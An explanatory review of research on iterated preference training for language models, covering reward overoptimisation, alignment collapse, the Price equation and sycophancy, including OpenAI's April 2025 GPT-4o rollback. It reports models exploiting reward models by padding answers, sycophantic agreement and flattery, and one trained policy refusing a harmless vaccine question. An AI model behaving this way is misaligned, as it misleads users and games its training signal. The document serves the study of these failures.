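When one model trains on outputs selected by a fixed standard, a larger share of selected outputs brings the model closer to that standard. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that this can fail when two models train on each other's outputs. In the paper's analysis, each model learns from a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and selected outputs, and some of the outputs come from the other model. With enough real data and under some smoothness assumptions, both models settle at a stable point.

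More curation can have a lasting effect opposite to its immediate one. For example, suppose that curation makes one model's answers 1 unit clearer and 2 units briefer in every round. A second model then rewrites these answers before the first trains on them. The rewriting turns each unit of brevity into a loss of 0.8 units of clarity, and each unit of clarity into a gain of 0.8 units of brevity. Answers are 1 unit clearer than at the start after the first round, but they eventually settle at 0.37 units less clear and 1.7 units briefer. A developer who tested only the first round would conclude that curation improves clarity.

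Zhang and colleagues illustrate the reversal with a text model and an image model, but the two affect each other so strongly that repeated training would move them away from the stable point instead of towards it. The reversal can also happen with weaker links, as the clarity example shows. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 24-dimensional models, extra curation of one model improved that model but made the other worse by its own standard when the link was strong.

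They also trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one with choosers who liked warm colours and one with choosers who liked cool colours. Half of the images in each training set were real. They then added 2,000 chosen images to the 8,000 that the warm model used in each round. This raised the warm model's score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but lowered it in a setting with a higher share. Some of the added images came from the cool model, so part of the added curation worked against the warm model's choosers. Adding them also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the source of chosen data matters than that people's choices are harmful.

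Evaluating a model only on its intended task can miss such effects. In a further test, one language model summarised long articles, a second paraphrased short texts, and each was trained only on data from the other. Each model's scores on its own task hardly changed, but its scores on the other's type of text improved.

### Narrowing without a chooser

A model's outputs can become less varied even when nobody selects among them. Suppose a model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, and the next model learns only from 100 of its outputs. The chance that none of them contains that answer is 37%, and if none does, the next model would never write it again. This is one mechanism behind model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they train repeatedly on generated data. Zhang and colleagues recount that Shumailov and colleagues found such training can make rare outputs disappear, while other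 researchers found that keeping real data in the mixture can prevent or limit the damage.

This loss doesn't depend on what people like. If our annotator's favourite kind of answer starts out rare, it may disappear by chance before she can choose it. Large training sets reduce this risk, but any kind of answer that has become rare faces it again in every round.

The learner's own biases can also change what passes from one round to the next. Psychologists and linguists study this as iterated learning, in which each person learns a language from examples that the previous learner produced. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners who use Bayes' rule to combine their prior expectations with the examples they hear. If each learner chooses a language at random according to the resulting probabilities, the distribution of languages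 converges over successive learners to their shared prior, whatever the starting language.

For example, suppose each learner initially thinks language A has a 60% chance of being the right one and language B 40%. Each hears one word from the previous speaker, and the word fits that speaker's language 90% of the time. A learner adopts A with probability 93% after hearing a word typical of A, and 14% after hearing one typical of B. Even if the first speaker uses B, the tenth learner after her has a 59% chance of speaking A. With more learners, this chance approaches the prior of 60%, so almost no information about the first speaker's language remains.

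Learners who always adopt the most probable language can exaggerate the prior. If they all began 95% sure that the language was A, hearing one word typical of B would never change their choice, so every learner would adopt A.

Ferbach and colleagues' model is the opposite extreme, because their perfect learner adds no bias and only the chooser changes the policy. Real language models have tendencies from their design and earlier training, so the learner's bias and the chooser's preferences may both act in the same loop. If answers grow longer over ten rounds of selection, the choosers may prefer long answers, or the model may drift towards them whatever people choose. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects model collapse with the research on cultural transmission.

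A developer can test whether the choosers' preferences are making answers longer by running the same number of rounds with winners picked at random. If answers lengthen just as much, the preferences are not the explanation. Several random runs would also help separate chance from the learner's bias, since chance should lengthen answers in some runs and shorten them in others, while bias should change their length in the same direction each time.

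## New labels in every round

Unlike repeated selection, a round that collects new labels gives a developer new evidence of the annotators' criteria, so loss is not inevitable. But the new round may not repair what the last one lost, depending on whether the fault lies in the reward model, the policy or the labels.

### How training exploits a reward model

Suppose our annotator compares answers of 20 to 100 words in the first round. She usually prefers the longer ones, despite her half-point for brevity, because they have room for the right explanation. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, which roughly matches her preferences in this range. Training then moves the policy towards 400-word answers, because they score higher still. Nobody has compared answers of that length, so the reward model is extrapolating from shorter ones, and our annotator would reject most of the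 400-word answers as padded.

A reward model is least reliable on outputs unlike those in its training data, and training moves the policy towards such outputs. The policy stops writing unfamiliar kinds of answer that the reward model underrates and writes more and more of those it overrates. Reward overoptimisation arises because the answers that become common are disproportionately those with inflated scores.

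Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements to plot a full curve would have cost too much, so they used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a policy against each. As optimisation continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

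Two formulas described the gold score well, one for choosing the best of $n$ outputs and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and the gold score starts at zero. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. When $\beta$ is larger, the reward model's errors reduce quality sooner. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

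For reinforcement learning, if $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at about 1.5 when the policy has moved 55 nats and is back to zero by 400 nats.

Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More labels also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many labels improved it substantially. Aouad and colleagues note that the paper gives no explicit law for the effect of dataset size. A KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

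The problem also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its rise and fall.

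Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is truly only 1 point above average. The developer gets half the improvement that the scores indicate, but higher scores still mean better answers. For quality to fall, the errors must grow as the outputs become less familiar, as they do with the 400-word answers. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors of this kind.

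### The predicted gain from several rounds

New labels on the policy's latest outputs make those outputs familiar again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each step, and each new model is as good on the current outputs as the first was on the original ones. The final gold score is then higher than after a single round by

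$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With the constants above, a single round that covers a distance of 20 ends with a gold score of zero. Splitting that distance into four rounds of 5 raises the final score to about 5.6.

In this calculation, new rounds reduce only the losses that $\beta$ measures. Independent noise lowers $\alpha$, which the calculation holds fixed. A developer who adds each round's labels to a growing dataset should do better, since more labels also reduce the noise.

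In another respect the calculation is far too optimistic. If each round stops at its own peak, the predicted score after $k$ rounds is $k$ times the best score of one round, so quality would rise without limit as rounds are added. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to fail beyond some number of rounds and left the question to later experiments.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

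Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such an experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they generated two answers to each of 1,000 prompts with the latest policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, and used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label the better answer. They trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters (160 million in some runs) on the labels, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds for each configuration, using eight random seeds for all but one configuration, which had four seeds. Throughout training, they scored the policy's answers to 2,000 prompts that it had not trained on.

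In the best configuration, the gap between the reward model's average score and the gold score narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but in the fourth, policies that had started afresh still had positive gold scores at those distances. Most methods improved less after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

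The averages don't show some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the two models and found that the distributions moved apart again at large distances in every round, fastest in the first.

The experiment compared several ways of carrying information from one round to the next:

| What carries over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | All rounds, a sample from every round, or the latest round only | Keeping all labels worked best; a sample did slightly better than the latest labels alone |
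| Reward models | The latest model, the mean score of all models, the lowest score of any model, or a model with averaged parameters | Little difference at 70 million parameters; at 160 million, the mean and the lowest score came close to the results of keeping all labels |
| Starting policy | The original policy, the last policy, or a blend | The original was most reliable; the blend improved steadily on average; the last policy did worst |

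Keeping all the labels also meant that the reward model had 4,000 labelled pairs by the fourth round instead of 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reward models needed about 2,000 pairs before they learned much. Their setting was different, but part of the advantage of keeping old labels may come from passing a similar threshold. Industrial datasets are far above it, so keeping old labels might matter less with them.

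The runs that used only the latest labels show more clearly how much it helps to label new outputs. Their fourth reward model was trained on 1,000 pairs, the same number as the first, and the policy again started from the original. Yet the gold score no longer collapsed at large distances. The main difference was that the labels now compared outputs from a trained policy, so these labels seem to have been more useful than the same number of labels on the original policy's outputs. This was the one configuration with only four seeds.

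### Why some policies did not recover

The policies that continued from the previous round's state, with a sample of labels from every round, overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies trained on the same kind of data but restarted each round improved every time, so the reward models were good enough to support improvement. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' poor results to the loss of variety that comes with prolonged training.

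If an overoptimised policy pads 99.9% of its answers, only about two of 1,000 new pairs will contain both a padded answer and a brief one. The new labels can show which padded answers are worse, but they include almost no comparisons between padded and brief answers. Older labels may include those comparisons, which is a reason to keep them.

A good reward model is not enough to restore brief answers, because the training algorithm can reward only the answers that the policy produces. If the policy writes 256 answers at a time, there is a 77% chance that none of them is brief. Restarting from the original policy immediately makes brief answers common again.

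A drawback of restarting is that each round has to relearn the last round's improvements through the reward model, because the policy can't build on them directly. The blended start was meant to avoid this by mixing the parameters of a round's starting policy with those of the policy that round produced. It could not rescue the most severely overoptimised runs. It did better with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suspect that it might match a full restart after more rounds.

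Further rounds may still not converge on a reward model that retraining would leave unchanged. Wolf and colleagues considered whether the process must converge. The known guarantee requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning often violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the best one.

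### How a policy shapes its own judge

Each policy generates the answers used to train the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that ordinary training goes wrong because it ignores this influence and treats the current reward model as fixed.

They describe the rounds as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing outputs, and the reward model responds by fitting labels on them. If the policy took that response into account, it would maximise the current score plus a steering term:

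$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if training gave slightly more weight to answer $y$. The vector $\bar g$ is the direction of shift that would raise the policy's average score. The term is positive if writing $y$ would make the next reward model score the policy higher on average.

This may look like an incentive to corrupt the judge. But if the labels are accurate, retraining on an overrated answer lowers its score, so a policy that looked ahead would have less reason to write it. A simplified form of the term makes this explicit when the reward model learns from true values:

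$$-\left(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\right)\,\lVert \nabla r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

$U$ is the answer's true value, and the last factor measures how strongly training on an answer changes that answer's own score. Overrated answers therefore receive a penalty, and underrated ones receive a bonus. Suppose the reward model gives a padded answer a score of 3 when its true value is 1, and gives a brief answer its true value of 2.5. If the last factor is 0.5, the padded answer's score drops to 2, which is below the brief answer's 2.5.

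Gauthier and colleagues call training with a steering term foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). Simplifying the term is important to the case for FPO because the exact term favours answers that would raise the policy's future scores, whether or not those scores are warranted. They prove that ordinary training settles on a suboptimal answer in one idealised case, but they do not prove in general that adding the exact term leads to better answers.

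The mathematics also assumes that the reward model always has a single best fit to its data, with the loss rising smoothly in every direction around it. Gauthier and colleagues checked this assumption at 81 points during a small simulation, and it failed at every one. Even so, the exact and simplified terms pushed the policy in nearly the same direction at most of those points.

### When alignment collapse occurs

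Leaving the steering term out of training leads to a failure they call alignment collapse. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates. By the time new labels have corrected those scores, the policy has moved on to other overrated answers, and the cycle continues.

Accurate new labels may not stop this if the reward model is too simple. Suppose our annotator likes three sentences of explanation and dislikes both one sentence and ten. A reward model that can only add or subtract a fixed amount per sentence can't represent a best length. It can learn only that more is better or that less is better, and either rule eventually pushes the policy too far. Gauthier and colleagues' simplest simulation had this flaw. The true value peaked at one point in a 50-dimensional space, but the reward model could represent only a straight slope. The policy came to exploit the 47 dimensions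 unrelated to true value.

They then used a small neural network as the reward model. It had two layers of 32 units and learned from only the latest 50 outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, with five new outputs in each, ordinary training improved the policy at first but never brought it close to the best answer. Two changes, tried separately, made a large difference:

- With 256 units per layer, the collapse largely disappeared.
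- With the small network and every past output kept, ordinary training came close to the best answer.

Storing 500 outputs instead of 50 did not reliably help.

### The test on a language model

Gauthier and colleagues also tried FPO on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest score. Ordinary training used only the reward model's score. One version of FPO corrected that score using the simulated judge's true preferences. The other estimated the correction from how the reward model's predictions had changed in its latest update, assuming that a score that had just fallen was probably too high. The estimated correction had the right sign 93% of the time.

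Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| FPO without them against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with true preferences against FPO without them | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

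FPO with true preferences has a clear advantage, but developers can't use it, because a developer who knew the true preference for every candidate answer wouldn't need a reward model. The practical version's advantage is much less certain. Nearly half of its comparisons were ties, and the paper's one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.029, where a two-sided test would give about 0.057. If quality lay on a single scale, the first two rows would imply that FPO with true preferences beats the practical version about 59% of the time. It won 65.8%, which is what we would expect if the practical version were slightly worse than ordinary training.

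The result is also hard to interpret because the simulated judge was a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B that rated each answer by the probability it assigned to the text. The "true preferences" therefore favored text that the original model was likely to write, and using them may have helped mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. A comparison with the untrained policy could have tested this, but the paper reports none. Without that comparison, the results also don't show whether ordinary training made the answers worse or only improved them less.

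The version with true preferences may have won some comparisons by being cautious. The judge had instructions to punish confident false statements, and in several published examples that version declined to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify your DNA, it said it couldn't provide information, while the ordinary policy correctly answered that none do. Gauthier and colleagues also trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gaps.

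### Reconciling the two results

Wolf and colleagues found that new rounds reduce overoptimisation, while Gauthier and colleagues found that they can sustain it. The procedures behind the two findings were very different:

| | Wolf and colleagues, best configuration | Gauthier and colleagues, collapsing network |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | New model each round, from the same pretrained base | One small network, updated continually |
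| Old data | All kept | Latest 50 outputs kept |
| Policy | Restarted each round | Continued |
| Rounds | 4, with 1,000 new pairs each | 4,000, with 5 new outputs each |
| True score | Improved, then began to level off | Improved, then stayed short of the best |

Each paper also contains runs that behaved more like the other's. When Wolf and colleagues continued training from the last policy, it failed to recover. When Gauthier and colleagues enlarged the reward model or kept all the data, the collapse mostly went away. The two papers' results are therefore compatible. New labels help when the reward model can represent the information in them and retains what it learned in earlier rounds, and when the policy's outputs are still varied enough for training to act on the corrected scores.

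The experiments differ on whether a policy needs to be restarted each round. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation, a policy that continued from round to round could do well if the reward model kept all past data. Wolf and colleagues' continued policies failed even though their reward models were trained on a sample of old labels, which may have been too small. Another likely reason is that the simulated policy had a fixed schedule of random variation around its current answer, so it kept trying alternatives until late in training. A language model has no such schedule, and training can make its outputs nearly identical. If this is right, a developer who can keep a policy's outputs varied may not need to restart it.

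The language-model test by Gauthier and colleagues comes closer to the conditions for collapse. Only the last layer of its reward model changed during training, and each update used only the latest few comparisons. A developer who keeps all the labels and retrains a large reward model should expect less benefit from FPO than that test found.

### What new labels leave uncorrected

New labels are most effective at revealing answers that the reward model scores too high, because the policy produces many of them and annotators then reject them. They are much less likely to reveal answers that it scores too low. Suppose the first reward model wrongly penalises numbered lists. The policy stops writing lists, so later pairs contain none and annotators never get the chance to choose one. The developer sees no sign of the mistake, because the answers that annotators do see may all be acceptable.

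*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the cause. In standard rounds, new pairs depend only on the policy's own randomness, so annotators judge whatever it happens to write. Some methods instead encourage the policy to try answers the reward model is uncertain about. This could bring the lists back, but only if the reward model is uncertain about them. If it is confidently wrong about them, the developer would have to add lists to the comparisons.

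New labels also repeat the judge's mistakes. Gao and colleagues distinguish the errors they measured, which are differences between a reward model and its labels, from differences between the labels and what people really want. An annotator who mistakes length for thoroughness will do so in every batch, and a reward model that fits those labels better will reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

A test with an AI judge suggests that new rounds may be slow to correct a trait that chosen answers tend to have. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) examined an unwanted bias that preference training had amplified. In each new round, GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 2,560 new prompts. The researchers kept all earlier data and restarted the policy every time, as in Wolf and colleagues' best configuration. The bias grew as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It grew more slowly in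 the fourth, and the new labels largely suppressed it only in the fifth. By then the dataset contained fewer pairs in which the chosen answer had the bias and the rejected one did not. There was also a trade-off between reducing the bias and maintaining answer quality.

In both Wolf and colleagues' experiment and Gauthier and colleagues' simulations, the judge applied the same standard throughout, so neither tests the effects of human mistakes or criteria drift. This matters most for the finding that a developer should keep all the data, because people's old labels can go out of date, unlike a fixed judge's. The simulations therefore support keeping old labels only as long as annotators would still give them.

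### Results from rounds with human labels

Developers who collect new human labels report improvement from round to round. Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's chat characters, published results for the versions they built between January and July 2024. People who compared the models' answers with GPT-4o's preferred the third version 37.4% of the time and the seventh 46.2%. Each new version also beat the one before it in more than half of the comparisons, whether people or the reward model scored them.

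Each version was a small improvement on the last. If there were no ties and the models' strengths lay on a single scale, a rise from 37.4% to 46.2% over four versions would mean that each version beat the previous one about 52% of the time. Small gains are still valuable if they accumulate, and these showed no sign of the recurring collapse that Gauthier and colleagues describe. The team also tested three early versions on users of the product. Engagement rose each time, but the samples were small and some confidence intervals included zero.

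These results can't show how much of the improvement came from labelling newer outputs, because collecting the same number of labels at the start might have worked nearly as well. Bai and colleagues came closer to an answer by comparing two policies trained on equal amounts of data, but only part of the gain they found can be attributed to the weekly rounds.

Rising win rates are also weak evidence that the policy still weighs criteria as the annotators do. Suppose one version's answers are correct often enough to satisfy our annotator but longer than she likes, and the next version's answers are correct more often and even longer. She will usually prefer the newer version. Her half-point for brevity could stop having any effect on the policy's answers even as the win rate rose in every round.

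## Traits that repeated selection strengthens

Selection can also spread a trait that no annotator asked for. Suppose half of a model's answers are detailed, and 60% of the detailed answers open with a compliment to the user, compared with 40% of the less detailed ones. An annotator who ignores compliments picks the detailed answer 70% of the time when a pair contains one detailed and one less detailed answer. If the next model trains on the winners, 60% of its answers will be detailed and 52% will open with a compliment, both up from 50%.

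If selection for detail continues until every answer is detailed, the share of answers containing compliments will level off at 60%, assuming that training doesn't change how often detailed answers contain them. This limit doesn't apply to a trait that annotators favour for its own sake or that directly raises a reward model's score.

### The Price equation

George Price, a former chemist and science journalist, worked out the general rule around 1970 while studying natural selection. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it as a sum of two effects, selection and transmission:

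$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z]$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average of a trait, and $z$ is its value in one output, for example 1 if the output contains a compliment and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w$ is the factor by which selection makes that output more or less common, and it averages 1. The covariance measures how much $w$ and $z$ rise and fall together. In the example, detailed answers have a weight of 1.2 and the others 0.8, which gives a covariance of 0.02, matching the two percentage points that compliments gained.

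The covariance equals the slope of the best-fit line of $w$ against $z$, multiplied by the variance of $z$. A trait therefore spreads quickly only if it predicts which outputs win and varies among them. If only 1% of answers contained compliments and the slope were the same, one round would raise that share by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The second term, transmission, covers everything that happens between selection and the next model. If 52% of the winners contain a compliment but the new model writes one 55% of the time, the extra three percentage points come from transmission. Earlier training may have given the model a tendency to compliment people that a little reinforcement brings out.

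Gardner stresses that the Price equation follows from definitions and doesn't predict anything. Some critics have compared it to telling a football team to win by scoring more goals. A developer can use it to decide what to measure, but has to repeat the measurement because the covariance can change from round to round, as it did with the bias in *Alignment Tampering*. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to many learning algorithms, including those that adjust a single set of parameters, and likewise presents it as a way of dividing change into components.

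### How the rule applies to a reward model

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived what amounts to the selection term for the standard training objective. If training reaches the optimum, the average of any trait $g$ changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's outputs. They also derived a version for choosing the best of $n$ outputs, in which a power of each output's rank takes the place of $e^{r/\beta}$.

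The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a trait can spread even if it lowers the average score. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and half correct it. Every correction scores 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is charming enough to score 3, so the agreeing answers average 0.3. With $\beta$ at 10, the share of answers that agree falls slightly, from 50% to 49.6%. With $\beta$ at 1, it rises to 64%. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect agreement to fall.

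A trait can covary positively with the score for three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. Annotators may want a little of the trait, such as a friendly tone, and get too much because the score keeps rising as the trait increases. They may mistake the trait for quality, in which case they would take back some of their choices if shown the error. Or the reward model may favour the trait because of how it generalises, even though the annotators' choices don't support it. Better-informed annotators would make fewer mistaken choices, but they wouldn't fix a reward model that generalises badly from good ones.

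### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user when the answer should correct or challenge them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

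To find out whether people's choices encourage models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from these features. Agreement with the user was one of the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points when the others were equal.

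Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined the same question in three datasets. They distinguished agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. They used a language model to score how far each answer agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid.

| Dataset | Chosen answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Share choosing the more agreeable answer, without ties |
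|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, but there are important exceptions. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as blaming someone unfairly, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by 23 percentage points of all pairs. The difference was 3 points in Anthropic's data, and in Community Alignment people slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

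Repeated selection can also turn a weak preference into a large effect. If half of a model's answers agree with the user and it trains only on the winners of pairs, a 59:41 preference for agreement raises that share to 87% in ten rounds. This assumes that the preference stays the same and that the model doesn't learn to tell valid claims from invalid ones. If it does learn the difference, most of the added agreement will be harmless.

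Sharma and colleagues held other features equal to see whether people reward agreement itself. The figures in the table also include choices that people made for other reasons, such as warmth or detail, if agreeable answers tended to have more of them. The table is the better guide for predicting what selection will do, because the Price equation includes the whole association between agreement and being chosen, whatever its cause.

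### Why annotators might reward agreement

Some people want support when they describe a quarrel with a friend. They may stand by their preference for a sympathetic answer without wanting an assistant that always takes their side, so repeated selection could produce more agreement than they want. With factual claims, the preference is more likely to be a mistake, because an annotator who shares the user's misconception will think the agreeing answer is correct.

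Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is therefore stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. The results from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, fit this conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their annotators, instructions and topics, so comparing them can't test it. A developer could test it by having other people label the same pairs.

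Reward models can also favour agreement with the user. In an experiment on factual questions, Shapira and colleagues used prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

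Selection worked against sycophancy on most of the prompts. The experiment started from finished reward models, so it can't show whether their bias came from the annotators or from the way the models generalised.

### Whether sycophancy grows during training

Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy in Claude 2 during reinforcement learning, which used a reward model trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. Two kinds of sycophancy increased as training went on. The model's feedback on a text depended more on whether the user said they liked it, and the model more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

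But the model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised examples probably contributed too. Internet text contains a lot of flattery, and the people who write example answers may be overly polite.

The same reward model could also reduce sycophancy. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes about poems and agreed less often with wrong suggestions. The covariance depends on both the reward model and what the policy writes, so the same reward model can strengthen a trait in one policy and weaken it in another. The two tests also used different prompts and optimisation methods.

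Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether an automatic judge can introduce sycophancy when nobody asks for it. They chose 20 attractive values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and had a language model write marking criteria for each. The request didn't mention agreement, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong.

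They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. For each of 20 values, they trained one copy with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. They measured how often each copy agreed with users when it shouldn't have. On average, the difference between the two copies was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. By the end, the copy trained for the value was more sycophantic than the copy trained against it for all 20 values.

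This is good evidence that the effect of a biased standard grows as training continues, but the effect was small (39.9% compared with 36.9%) even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions. Like the Claude 2 measurements, these results come from a single training run with a fixed reward, so they can't show what happens when annotators label the new outputs.

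Context can also make a model more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Without other context, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so the trait is far from universal in recent systems. Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. If a product adds memory of its users, the resulting increase in sycophancy could therefore be mistaken for an effect of training on their feedback.

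### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update involved changes to both feedback and memory. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

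OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but the company believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can easily have this effect together. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above flattery, and the thumbs signal scores flattery 3 points above a correction. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.2 points. Raising that weight to 24% cuts the lead to 0.04 points, and the model still favours corrections. Raising it again to 28% puts flattery ahead by 0.12 points.

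OpenAI did not catch the model's sycophancy in its tests before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and the company decided to release it.

That trial was not an independent check, because users' immediate reactions had already helped select outputs during training. The trial again used immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings and direct comparisons between versions, to help select the model for release, so a model that had learned to please users in the moment would be expected to do well.

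By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

It is unclear how much of the change came from user feedback. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect from memory. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports results from training the model without the thumbs signal while keeping everything else the same, which would be the most direct test. The episode also involves only two versions of a model, so it doesn't show sycophancy building up over several rounds.

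### Length

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) was an early investigation of length correlations in RLHF. Even a modest correlation between length and reward can make answers much longer over repeated rounds. Suppose a model's answers average 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, length and reward are both normally distributed, and the correlation between them is 0.3. The highest-scoring of eight answers has a reward about 1.42 standard deviations above average, so it is typically $0.3 \times 1.42 \times 60$, or about 26 words, longer than average. If the spread and the correlation stayed the same, ten rounds of training on the highest-scoring answers would more than double the average length.

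All three explanations are plausible for length. Some annotators want detail, and others may mistake length for thoroughness.

Miao and colleagues got shorter answers with InfoRM than with an ordinary reward model trained on the same labels. Some of the extra length therefore probably came from how the ordinary model generalised, which is evidence that reward models add a bias of their own. They compared trained policies, so the result doesn't show how length changed from one round to the next.

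Newer models don't seem to be converging on one answer length. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared open models from five families, using one release per family from each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The average difference in length between models' answers to the same prompt grew by 31.5% from 2024 to 2026. Developers may be controlling length in different ways, or selection may be lengthening some models' answers faster than others'. The models also differed in size and design, so the figures can't show which explanation is right.

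### Convincing errors

Annotators rarely want to be persuaded of something false, so a preference for convincing errors usually means that they have mistaken persuasiveness for quality.

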